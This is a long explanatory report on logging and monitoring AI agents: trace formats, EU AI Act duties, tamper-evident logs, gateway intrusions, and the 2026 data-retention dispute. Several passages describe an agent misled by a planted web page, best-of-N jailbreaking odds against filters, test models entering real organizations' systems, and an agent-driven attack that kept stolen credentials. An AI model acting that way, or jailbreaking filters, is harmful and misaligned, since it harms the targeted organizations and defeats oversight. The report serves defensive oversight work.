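If the clerk's agent accepted a fraudster's announcement, all three might apply. The false page would be a contextual factor, accepting it without checking the company's own supplier list would be a poor decision, and the lack of a filter for suspicious pages would be a system factor. An investigator who had only the agent's final answer couldn't tell these factors apart, and the company might fix the wrong one.

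The table applies their list of records to the invoice case.

| Record | What the provider would keep | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs | The developer's standing instructions, the clerk's prompt, and text from files and web pages | Whether the false announcement reached the model |
| Model outputs | Replies, tool calls and written reasoning | What the agent did with the announcement |
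| Surrounding software | The inputs and outputs of filters and of the code that passes data to and from tools | Whether a filter failed, or cut off part of a page |
| Tool use | Actions, results, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent saw an error, or changed anything |
| Versions | The exact model and system, their settings, and a list of recent changes | Whether an update caused the mistake |

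Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only part of the records, such as redacted logs, the versions involved and a description of the tools. The provider would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the same version of the model to rerun the event.

Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the provider extends if someone needs to investigate. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years after a detected violation. In their view, agents that help with financial decisions or use people's shopping accounts would justify longer retention even before anything went wrong. They would still allow zero data retention for approved customers, accepting that a full investigation may then be impossible.

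This list goes beyond what the products described earlier give their customers. Anthropic's transcripts, for instance, leave out the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want providers to keep it, though they acknowledge that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The Mythos 5 incident is a good reason to read the reasoning only after the tool calls.

Sharing tool-call records may be harder than creating them. No secure system exists for sending such sensitive records between companies and investigators, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyze them. Companies also worry about liability, which gives them a reason to log less.

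### Joining several parties' records

An investigator needs to know which records belong to the same task. OpenTelemetry, the standard that Cowork and Codex can use to export events, groups the records of a task into a trace. Each trace is made up of timed steps called spans. A span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that caused it, and an identifier shared by the whole trace.

The clerk's task could produce a joined record like this:

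1. Her agent software creates a trace identifier when she submits the request.
2. It sends that identifier to the provider along with the prompt.
3. The provider records the model call, the search and the connector call as separate spans, all with the same identifier.
4. The provider passes the identifier to the cloud drive, which stores it beside the entry for each file the agent opens.
5. An investigator searches the three logs for the identifier and puts the steps in order.

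If any party drops the identifier, the investigator has to match records by time and account. That might be easy when one clerk is making a few calls, but not when 500 employees' agents share a key.

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem inside a single system at IBM. Five of the system's agents record their model and tool calls as traces, but each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing the trace's identifier between agents would make the request easier to follow, but the system didn't yet do so. Coordination between an AI provider and thousands of outside services will presumably take a while, given that agents within one company's system didn't yet share an identifier.

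A matching identifier doesn't prove that two records describe the same event, because anyone who has seen the identifier can copy it. The identifier could also harm privacy if several outside services used it to link a person's activities. Creating a new identifier for each task would limit this linking.

The parties also need a shared vocabulary for model and tool calls, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* supplies. But the tool's inputs and results are optional fields, and OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to record instructions, prompts or replies unless the user turns this on. A provider could therefore follow the conventions exactly and still give the clerk's company a record without the search query.

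The vocabulary is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says the conventions have moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and notes that the new repository had no official release by August 21. Companies can use the conventions now, but field names may change before the first stable version.

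### A sample record of the hosted search

The record below, with invented values, shows what a provider could keep for the clerk's search. Several fields come from OpenTelemetry's tool-call conventions, and the names for agents and conversations also appear in documentation from Axiom, a logging vendor. The fields marked "added" aren't among the conventions' tool-call fields, but an investigator would want them.

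| Field | Sample value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e40, the same for every step of the task | Standard for any span |
| Span and parent | 0b42, caused by model call 09fa | Standard for any span |
| Start and duration | November 12, 2026, 14:15:22; 1.8 seconds | Standard for any span |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | web_search | Recommended |
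| `gen_ai.tool.type` | extension | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_3817 | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Query: Quillby Paper new company name | Optional |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Titles and addresses of five pages, with the passages returned | Optional |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | invoice-matcher-02 | Agent field, repeated here |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_2206 | Conversation field, repeated here |
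| User | The clerk's work account | Added |
| Location | The provider's machine; search results from an outside company | Added |
| Page fingerprints | A short code computed from each page's full text | Added |
| Sequence | Record 48,211, with the fingerprint of record 48,210 | Added |

The type "extension" means that the tool ran on the agent's side, while "function" would mean that the client's software ran it. Some agents run on a customer's own server, so the type doesn't reliably show whose machine ran the tool. The added location field provides that information.

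Suppose Quillby Paper never changed its name, and the company discovers the fraud three weeks later. The company could use the search record to answer some of its questions.

| Question | Search record | Other records needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent search for, and when? | Yes | None |
| Which pages did it receive? | Yes, if the provider recorded results | None |
| What did the false page say that day? | Only the passages returned; a fingerprint can confirm a saved copy | A saved copy of the page |
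| Did the search company receive this query? | No independent confirmation | The search company's log |
| Was the clerk really at her laptop? | It shows her account only | The device's sign-in log |
| Which invoice file prompted the search? | It points to the model call that came before | The provider's record of that call, and the device's file log |
| Which purchase orders did the agent open? | No | The connector's record and the cloud drive's log |
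| Did anyone pay the invoice? | No | The company's accounting system |

From the second row, the company could identify the page that misled the agent, which it can't do from today's transcript. It could also check whether other employees' agents had read that page. By default, however, the record would show only that a search took 1.8 seconds.

### What current logging methods leave out

Much of the research on agent logs concerns software that companies build and run themselves, but its gaps also matter for hosted tools. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and compares logging methods by where they record activity, what they record and how.

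A method can record a whole run, individual calls to models and tools, or communication between agents and other systems. Most methods record local activity well, such as an agent's own model and tool calls, but fewer consistently record the links between parties. An investigator could have detailed records from both the agent and the cloud drive but no reliable way to connect them.

The logs commonly record inputs, outputs, times and costs, but less often reasoning and permissions. If the clerk's agent opened the payroll folder, a log without permissions would show that it succeeded but not whether anyone had meant to allow it. Analysts sometimes use a model to reconstruct missing reasoning from the recorded actions, but Wang and colleagues point out that the result is an inference rather than something the original agent produced.

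Most methods build logging into the agent's own software, which makes it easy to tell which task an action belongs to. Others log from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. These can catch activity that the agent's software doesn't report, but it is often hard to trace that activity to a particular agent or task. Only a few methods combine the two approaches, although each covers much of what the other misses.

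The same entry can mean different things in two providers' logs, even after both logs are converted to a common format. One provider might record a search as successful when the search company answers, and another only when the answer contains results. A company that combined the two logs would get misleading totals. Before relying on them, someone would need to run the same search, one that returns no results, through both products and compare the entries.

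### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will require some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that matches invoices probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk.

The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. That company may not be the one that runs the underlying AI service. A recruitment firm that builds a hiring agent on OpenAI's models and sells it would normally be the agent's provider under the Act. An employer that uses the agent is a "deployer".

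| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's developer, through its design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The system's developer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organization using the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. It lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention tool calls, such as web searches, so a developer would have to decide whether the logs need to include them. If a hiring agent looked up applicants online, its risks would be hard to identify without a record of its searches.

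Both six-month periods are minimums, and the right period depends on the system's purpose. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods. A company that used Microsoft's Copilot in a high-risk system would need to check its retention settings, because Copilot keeps audit records for 180 days by default, slightly less than six months.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. An amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

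The phrase "under its control" could leave a gap for hosted tools. If the recruitment firm's agent searches the web on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI may hold the only full record of the search. The firm and the employer only have to keep logs they control, which might not include this record. But the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the developers need. The recruitment firm could use that agreement to secure the search records, preferably before its first customer has an incident.

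A different part of the Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which companies would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company with poor logs could meet that standard with a very short report.

### The provider records its own conduct

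A log kept by the provider is the provider's own account. Microsoft's lost logs and the file names missing from Copilot's records seem to have been honest mistakes, but a provider facing a lawsuit over an agent's behavior would have a motive to omit records, or at least to delay producing them.

The simplest protection is a copy of the log that the customer holds. The provider sends each record to the customer's own storage as soon as it creates it, and the customer decides how long to keep it. The provider can't later shorten that period, remove file names or delete an embarrassing entry. The copy can't include records that the provider never sends, but numbering every record would let the customer notice missing ones. If record 48,212 arrives straight after record 48,209, the customer knows that two are missing.

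Tamper-evident records make later changes detectable. The provider computes a fingerprint for each record with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one letter changes. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

fingerprint of record *n* = hash(record *n* + fingerprint of record *n* − 1)

If the provider altered record 48,211, its fingerprint would change, and so would every later one. The provider could recompute all these fingerprints, so someone else has to hold one for comparison. For example, the provider could send the latest fingerprint to the customer every hour. The customer could then check the whole history up to that point without having stored it.

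The same method can allow deletion. If the chain covers a fingerprint of the search results instead of their text, the provider can delete the text when its retention period ends and still show that nobody has altered the remaining record.

Neither protection helps if the provider writes a false record or never writes one. In that case, another party's log is better evidence, as when comparing the connector's calls with the cloud drive's entries. For hosted web access, a company can create such a log itself. It could ask its agent to fetch a page on the company's own website 100 times, then compare the website's log with the provider's.

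If the website shows 100 visits and the provider's log shows 97, the log is missing 3% of them. If all 100 appear, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a log that randomly lost 3% of calls would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The test would also miss a fault that affected only certain tools or happened only when the system was busy.

Together, these measures would catch most accidental failures and make deliberate changes risky. A dishonest provider could still omit a call to a tool that only it runs, and the customer would need an outside auditor to find out. This gap is fairly small compared with having no record of hosted tools.

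### Local tools and private agents

A more detailed provider log, like today's transcripts, couldn't show what a local tool did to the user's computer. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a person's computer and changed the system until it stopped working.

A device log is the natural remedy. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a tool that can provide one, AgentSight, which monitors an agent's exchanges with its model and its effects on the operating system without relying on the agent's own software. It can produce a second record of a local tool call if the company installs it before the incident.

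An agent that runs entirely on the user's own hardware, using a downloaded model, has no AI provider to keep records. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could instead ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they keep logs. They also suggest that outside services could refuse agents without a recognized identifier, much as a bank refuses customers who won't identify themselves.

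Both ideas would give a few large companies more power over who can run an agent. They could also miss some agents, because a small operation wouldn't stand out to a cloud company, and an agent could use a website through an ordinary browser and pass for a person. Chan and colleagues would start with voluntary standards and free software for attaching identifiers, and perhaps require identifiers only for dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

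These gaps matter less for the clerk's employer, which manages her laptop and chose her AI service. The employer can require logging on the device and forbid agents it doesn't know about. Provider logs would cover the steps the provider hosts.

### Cost and confidentiality

Complete logs can be large. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, and each record takes 2 kilobytes without the call's contents or 50 kilobytes with them. Assume plain cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and loading records into software where analysts can search them costs $3 per gigabyte.

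| | Without contents | With contents |
|---|---|---|
| New records a day | 2 GB | 50 GB |
| Six months of records (180 days) | 360 GB | 9,000 GB |
| Plain storage, once six months have accumulated | about $7 a month | about $180 a month |
| Loading into search software | $180 a month | $4,500 a month |

At these prices, storing the contents is cheap, but making all of them searchable is expensive. A company could load only the short records into its search software and keep the contents in plain storage, opening them when it needs to investigate an alert or complaint. For busy systems or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry similarly recommends storing the contents separately and putting a reference to them in each span.

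Separate storage also helps with confidentiality, which is the harder problem. A complete log would hold customer records, medical questions and passwords pasted into prompts. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's work, information about agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or providers could abuse. In 2026, a separate dispute arose over whether providers should keep such data for safety monitoring.

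People who use the log need not have access to all of it. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail a reader sees from how many records she can open. A manager might see only monthly totals. A security analyst might see tool names and times without users' names, and need a colleague's approval to open a particular prompt. An investigator looking into the Quillby fraud could read one full trace but not the clerk's other traces from that week.

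This still leaves a large store of private text that someone could steal or a court could demand. For many companies, a reasonable compromise would be to keep complete logs for a short time for ordinary work, and for longer when agents can move money or change important records. The company would lose the details of anything it discovered after the logs were deleted, which might include a fraud that surfaced after a year.

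### Gateways as targets

Many companies collect their records at an AI gateway, a server between their software and the AI services it uses. A gateway can hold the company's API keys, choose a model for each request, and log prompts and tool calls. Anyone who breaks into it may get the keys, the logs, and control over the choice of model all at once.

Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe intrusions that Microsoft investigated in three kinds of AI system: a gateway running LiteLLM (a popular open-source program), a document-retrieval system, and a system for running automated workflows. Microsoft concluded that the attackers probably got in through weaknesses in software exposed to the internet.

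Microsoft's monitoring recorded the intruders on the gateway collecting keys for AI services and for the gateway itself, reading the gateway's database, and preparing the machine to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention theft of stored prompts. The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers want gateways for their keys and computing power, but weaker evidence that they want the logs. Still, intruders who can read the database could also take any prompts stored there.

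Some gateways have very little protection. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security vendor Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that nearly 1 in 10 accepted a default master key or required no login. That share may not apply to gateways inside company networks, which the scan couldn't reach. In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported further serious flaws in LiteLLM.

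Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as carefully as their most sensitive store of passwords. Companies should install updates promptly, require a login everywhere, and keep the management pages off the public internet. Each team should have its own key with a spending limit, so that a stolen key does less damage. The gateway's account should have access only to the parts of the database it needs.

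A company can also have its gateway send each log record to separate storage, where the gateway can add new entries but not read or change old ones. An intruder in the gateway could then see requests that passed through during the break-in, but not six months of earlier prompts. The storage wouldn't hold any API keys, so breaking into it wouldn't give an attacker free use of the company's AI services.

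A company-run gateway misses the same hosted-tool activity as an inspecting proxy. A company that wants the gateway mainly to record that activity can instead have the provider send its logs directly to the separate storage, which avoids running another server that holds keys.

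## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' data for safety monitoring

Many companies with confidential data want their AI provider to keep no log of what they send. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models because it wanted to look for misuse spread over many requests. Business customers objected, and OpenAI offered a different arrangement. By November, both companies were rolling out systems that gave customers control of the stored data but let automated software check it.

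### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention, a provider commits not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff can't review this content and that the company doesn't train models on business customers' data unless they opt in. Customers need approval for the arrangement. For everyone else who builds on its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

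The commitment has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic can store data to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of misuse.

Agents often use features that fall outside the commitment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists code execution, uploaded files and the MCP connector as ineligible. The newest web search tool is also ineligible by default because it runs code to filter results, though developers can turn the filtering off. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block ineligible features. Even if the accounts clerk's employer had built her invoice agent on Anthropic's developer platform with zero data retention, Anthropic could store the purchase orders if the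 agent opened the cloud drive through the connector.

### Why checking one request at a time isn't enough

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any purchase over $500. An employee buys a $2,000 camera kit as five $400 parts over two weeks and charges two of them to a colleague's account. If the clerk checks each receipt against the limit and then shreds it, all five will pass. The clerk would probably notice the split purchase after keeping receipts for a month and comparing accounts.

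Safety checks under ordinary zero data retention can't connect what a user asks in separate conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a security researcher, but together they might point to an attack.

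Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter had a 99% chance of blocking each version, independently of the others, someone who sent 300 versions would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

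This example is a fairly weak argument for storing prompts. The filter would have blocked about 297 requests from the same person, and a provider could notice that by counting refusals, without keeping any text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention. Houze's example is a better argument, because a filter might let both questions through. To connect them, the provider's software would need to store some information about the content of each.

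### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for what it calls Mythos-class models, on every platform that offers them. These include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, though Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected only organizations with zero data retention. Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer accounts and from companies using Claude's chat or Cowork.

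By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems had flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for flagged content at two years.

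Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse in the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary individually, so detecting the theft requires watching for abnormal behavior over a longer period. Anthropic gave no figures, but the concern about stolen keys is reasonable, because Google thought the malware LAMEHUG probably used them and the NIK C2 attack tools search victims' computers for them.

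Anthropic's experience with its own tests also supports keeping records. In July, it reviewed stored transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, and in August it found a fourth. But at least two of them were more than 30 days old when Anthropic found them, so under a 30-day limit, the evidence would already have been deleted. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days was the right number.

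### Why business customers objected

According to Anthropic, its business customers generally understood the reasons for the rule, but many found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. To let another company hold sensitive data, they had to notify their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some customers handle privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and rules tightly limit who may see such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that data protection law may make it hard for European companies to approve storage by a provider.

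DeepLearning.AI's article reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined, because it didn't want to expose its private test questions.

Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still considered data retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests."

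### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change of course

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic customers who disliked the new rule.

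A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning its own alternative, which Anthropic announced on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's preview may have affected the timing, but it probably didn't prompt the design, since Anthropic said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

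The new system wasn't ready in September, so in the meantime Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1, though it had called retaining such data essential a few weeks earlier. Anthropic presumably thought these customers were unlikely to misuse its models. This resembles reputational trust, except that Anthropic was trusting the sender of the traffic instead of its destination. It has a similar weakness, because a criminal with a key stolen from a well-regarded bank would benefit from the bank's exemption.

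OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month. The paper seems to have appeared, because OpenAI now refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for details of the version that stores data on OpenAI's machines.

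Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. It works with Anthropic's developer platform and with Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's.

### How the two systems work

Convective summarizes OpenAI's implementation guide for customers who store the data themselves. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

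1. A safety classifier refers a prompt and its response for further checks, or the system selects them as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts them and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

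Anthropic's system appears to store more. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes customers keeping the model's inputs and outputs in their own cloud storage and does not mention sampling. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team that contains no prompts or responses.

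If OpenAI's system stores only referred and sampled requests, it could miss patterns made up of requests that look harmless one at a time. Suppose the classifier refers none of them and the system samples 5% of all requests, an invented figure. The chance of storing at least two requests from a pattern is then about 9% if the pattern has 10 requests and about 96% if it has 100. Sampling would therefore work much better against long patterns than short ones. A classifier that referred many borderline requests would reduce this difference, but the customer would have to store more.

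| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account, or OpenAI's machines in a separate version |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses to manage them | The customer, for data on OpenAI's machines; in the customer's own storage, OpenAI's key alone isn't enough if the customer turns on its own |
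| What software reads the data | Anthropic's monitoring, or a cloud provider's on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Who receives alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI in outline |
| Who may act | The customer's staff; Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain when Anthropic would step in | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal |
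| What the provider's staff learn | No prompts or responses; it is unclear how much they learn about each alert | The category and severity of each alert |

Customers pay for their own storage in both cases, and Anthropic's system also limits some features. Under this system, the batch service, which processes large groups of requests later, does not accept new batches. Customers that manage their own encryption key also lose a feature that makes the most capable models answer in a fixed format.

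### What the promise about employees means

Both companies promise that their employees won't read customers' content, but neither promises that its systems won't, a distinction DeepLearning.AI's article also draws. The model has to read a prompt to answer it, and the monitoring software has to scan the stored text for patterns.

The promise about employees is still valuable. Automated review may be acceptable to a law firm that mainly worries about a stranger reading a client's file. It may not be enough for a company that worries about a government ordering the provider to search for something else, or an intruder taking over the monitoring software. The provider also writes that software and can update it, so a customer has to trust future versions as well as the current one.

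Customer-held keys reduce the risk but don't remove it. A thief who copied the encrypted records couldn't read them without the keys. But the monitoring software needs some way to decrypt the records while it works, and anyone who could change that software might be able to use it to read them.

Hardware could make the promises easier to check. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an abstract for a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses two methods. Confidential computing protects data while a machine is processing it, even from the people who run the machine. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software is running on the machine. Tetali argues that these methods can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, but lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges.

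Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks OpenAI's design is entirely feasible but hard to verify, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. A bank can check who has opened its storage account, but that won't show what the provider's software did with the text it read there.

### Who handles the alerts

Regulated customers asked for their own employees to review alerts, because those employees already have the training and clearance to see the material. Wells Fargo, which helped shape Anthropic's system, welcomed keeping its logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection. But as Help Net Security notes, customers that review their own alerts have to provide the staff to do it.

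A large bank can probably manage that, but a 40-person software company may have nobody to read alerts overnight or on weekends. Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can review. The customers Anthropic consulted included every US bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, so their views may not represent those of smaller firms.

The analyst also needs records to investigate. An Anthropic Safety Case contains no prompts, and OpenAI expects customers to use information in their own systems. CBINEWS quotes Gogia's warning that OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record for the customer, and that zero data retention moves the work of gathering evidence without removing it. For example, a company with zero data retention on Claude Code cannot retrieve transcripts of sessions on users' machines through the Compliance API. Unless it can read the stored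 safety data or keeps its own log, it might know that an account was used suspiciously but not what the user asked for.

### If the customer is responsible

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a dishonest employee, but badly if the company's owners are using the model for fraud, because they would receive the warning.

OpenAI can partly answer this objection because it learns the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. But its staff would have to decide whether to cut off a business without seeing what the business had done. In a short summary, a company doing legitimate security testing might look much like a criminal. It could appeal by sharing the relevant prompts, but confidentiality duties would make that difficult for some companies.

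According to Anthropic's announcement, alerts go directly to customers, whose staff "take it from there." Under ordinary zero data retention, Anthropic keeps classifier results. If it also keeps them under the new system, it may still be able to act on them. The announcement doesn't explain what would happen if a customer ignored its alerts.

A customer that controls the storage might also delete the evidence. OpenAI requires customers to keep the records for 30 days, and its index should help it notice if any are missing.

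OpenAI also reserves the right to keep data after all. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, in two ways:

- **Private Retention:** OpenAI stores the content on its own machines, encrypted, and no person reviews it unless the law requires that.
- **Safety Retention:** if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

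The customer gets advance written notice in both cases. The notice is fair to an honest company, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere. These powers make OpenAI's position closer to Anthropic's than it seemed in August. Anthropic imposed retention on nearly all customers of its best models and then relaxed the rule, while OpenAI kept zero data retention as its normal offer and reserved the power to make exceptions.

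### What stored prompts can expose

Keeping prompts creates risks even if the provider never misuses them. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because the company had never stored their data.

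A company can therefore keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only if no court orders otherwise. People who had deleted private chats lost control over when those chats would be erased, though the order isn't evidence that anyone misused them.

Moving the records to the customer's storage may reduce this risk at the provider, but it creates a new store of sensitive text at the customer. A law firm that had zero data retention and kept no prompts might now hold a month of them, which someone suing the firm could request or an intruder could look for. According to the article, neither AI company had addressed whether a court could also demand customer-held logs in a lawsuit against the provider.

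Prompts can also leak without a court order. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts and identified three AI providers that intruders had breached. Someone tried stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention is a promise rather than a control. He works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping passwords and keys out of prompts, but his advice to remove them before sending makes sense under any retention policy.

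### Whether the monitoring works

There seems to be no independent evidence that either system detects misuse. Before the rollouts, DeepLearning.AI's article noted that neither company had published an independent audit. The later coverage of Anthropic's beta describes its features and quotes a satisfied customer, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI's white paper may explain its system's design well, but it isn't independent evidence because it is the company's own account.

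The case for looking across requests is much stronger than the evidence for these two products. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organizations. Checks on single requests could easily miss the connections between such steps. The example shows that these patterns occur, but not how many Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would catch.

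Both systems also have limits that a good detection rate on prompts wouldn't reveal. If they analyze only prompts and responses, they would miss an account like the one behind SesameOp, which never ran a model. A 30-day record wouldn't show the start of an intrusion that had lasted several months.

Outside testers could measure how well a provider detects misuse by staging it, much as companies can test their own security teams. With the provider's agreement, a customer could issue test keys, use each for ordinary work for two weeks, and then have a colleague use it from an unfamiliar place as a thief might. Testers would need many such attempts, and several kinds of misuse, to estimate the detection rate reliably. They would also need to report how often ordinary customers received false alerts.
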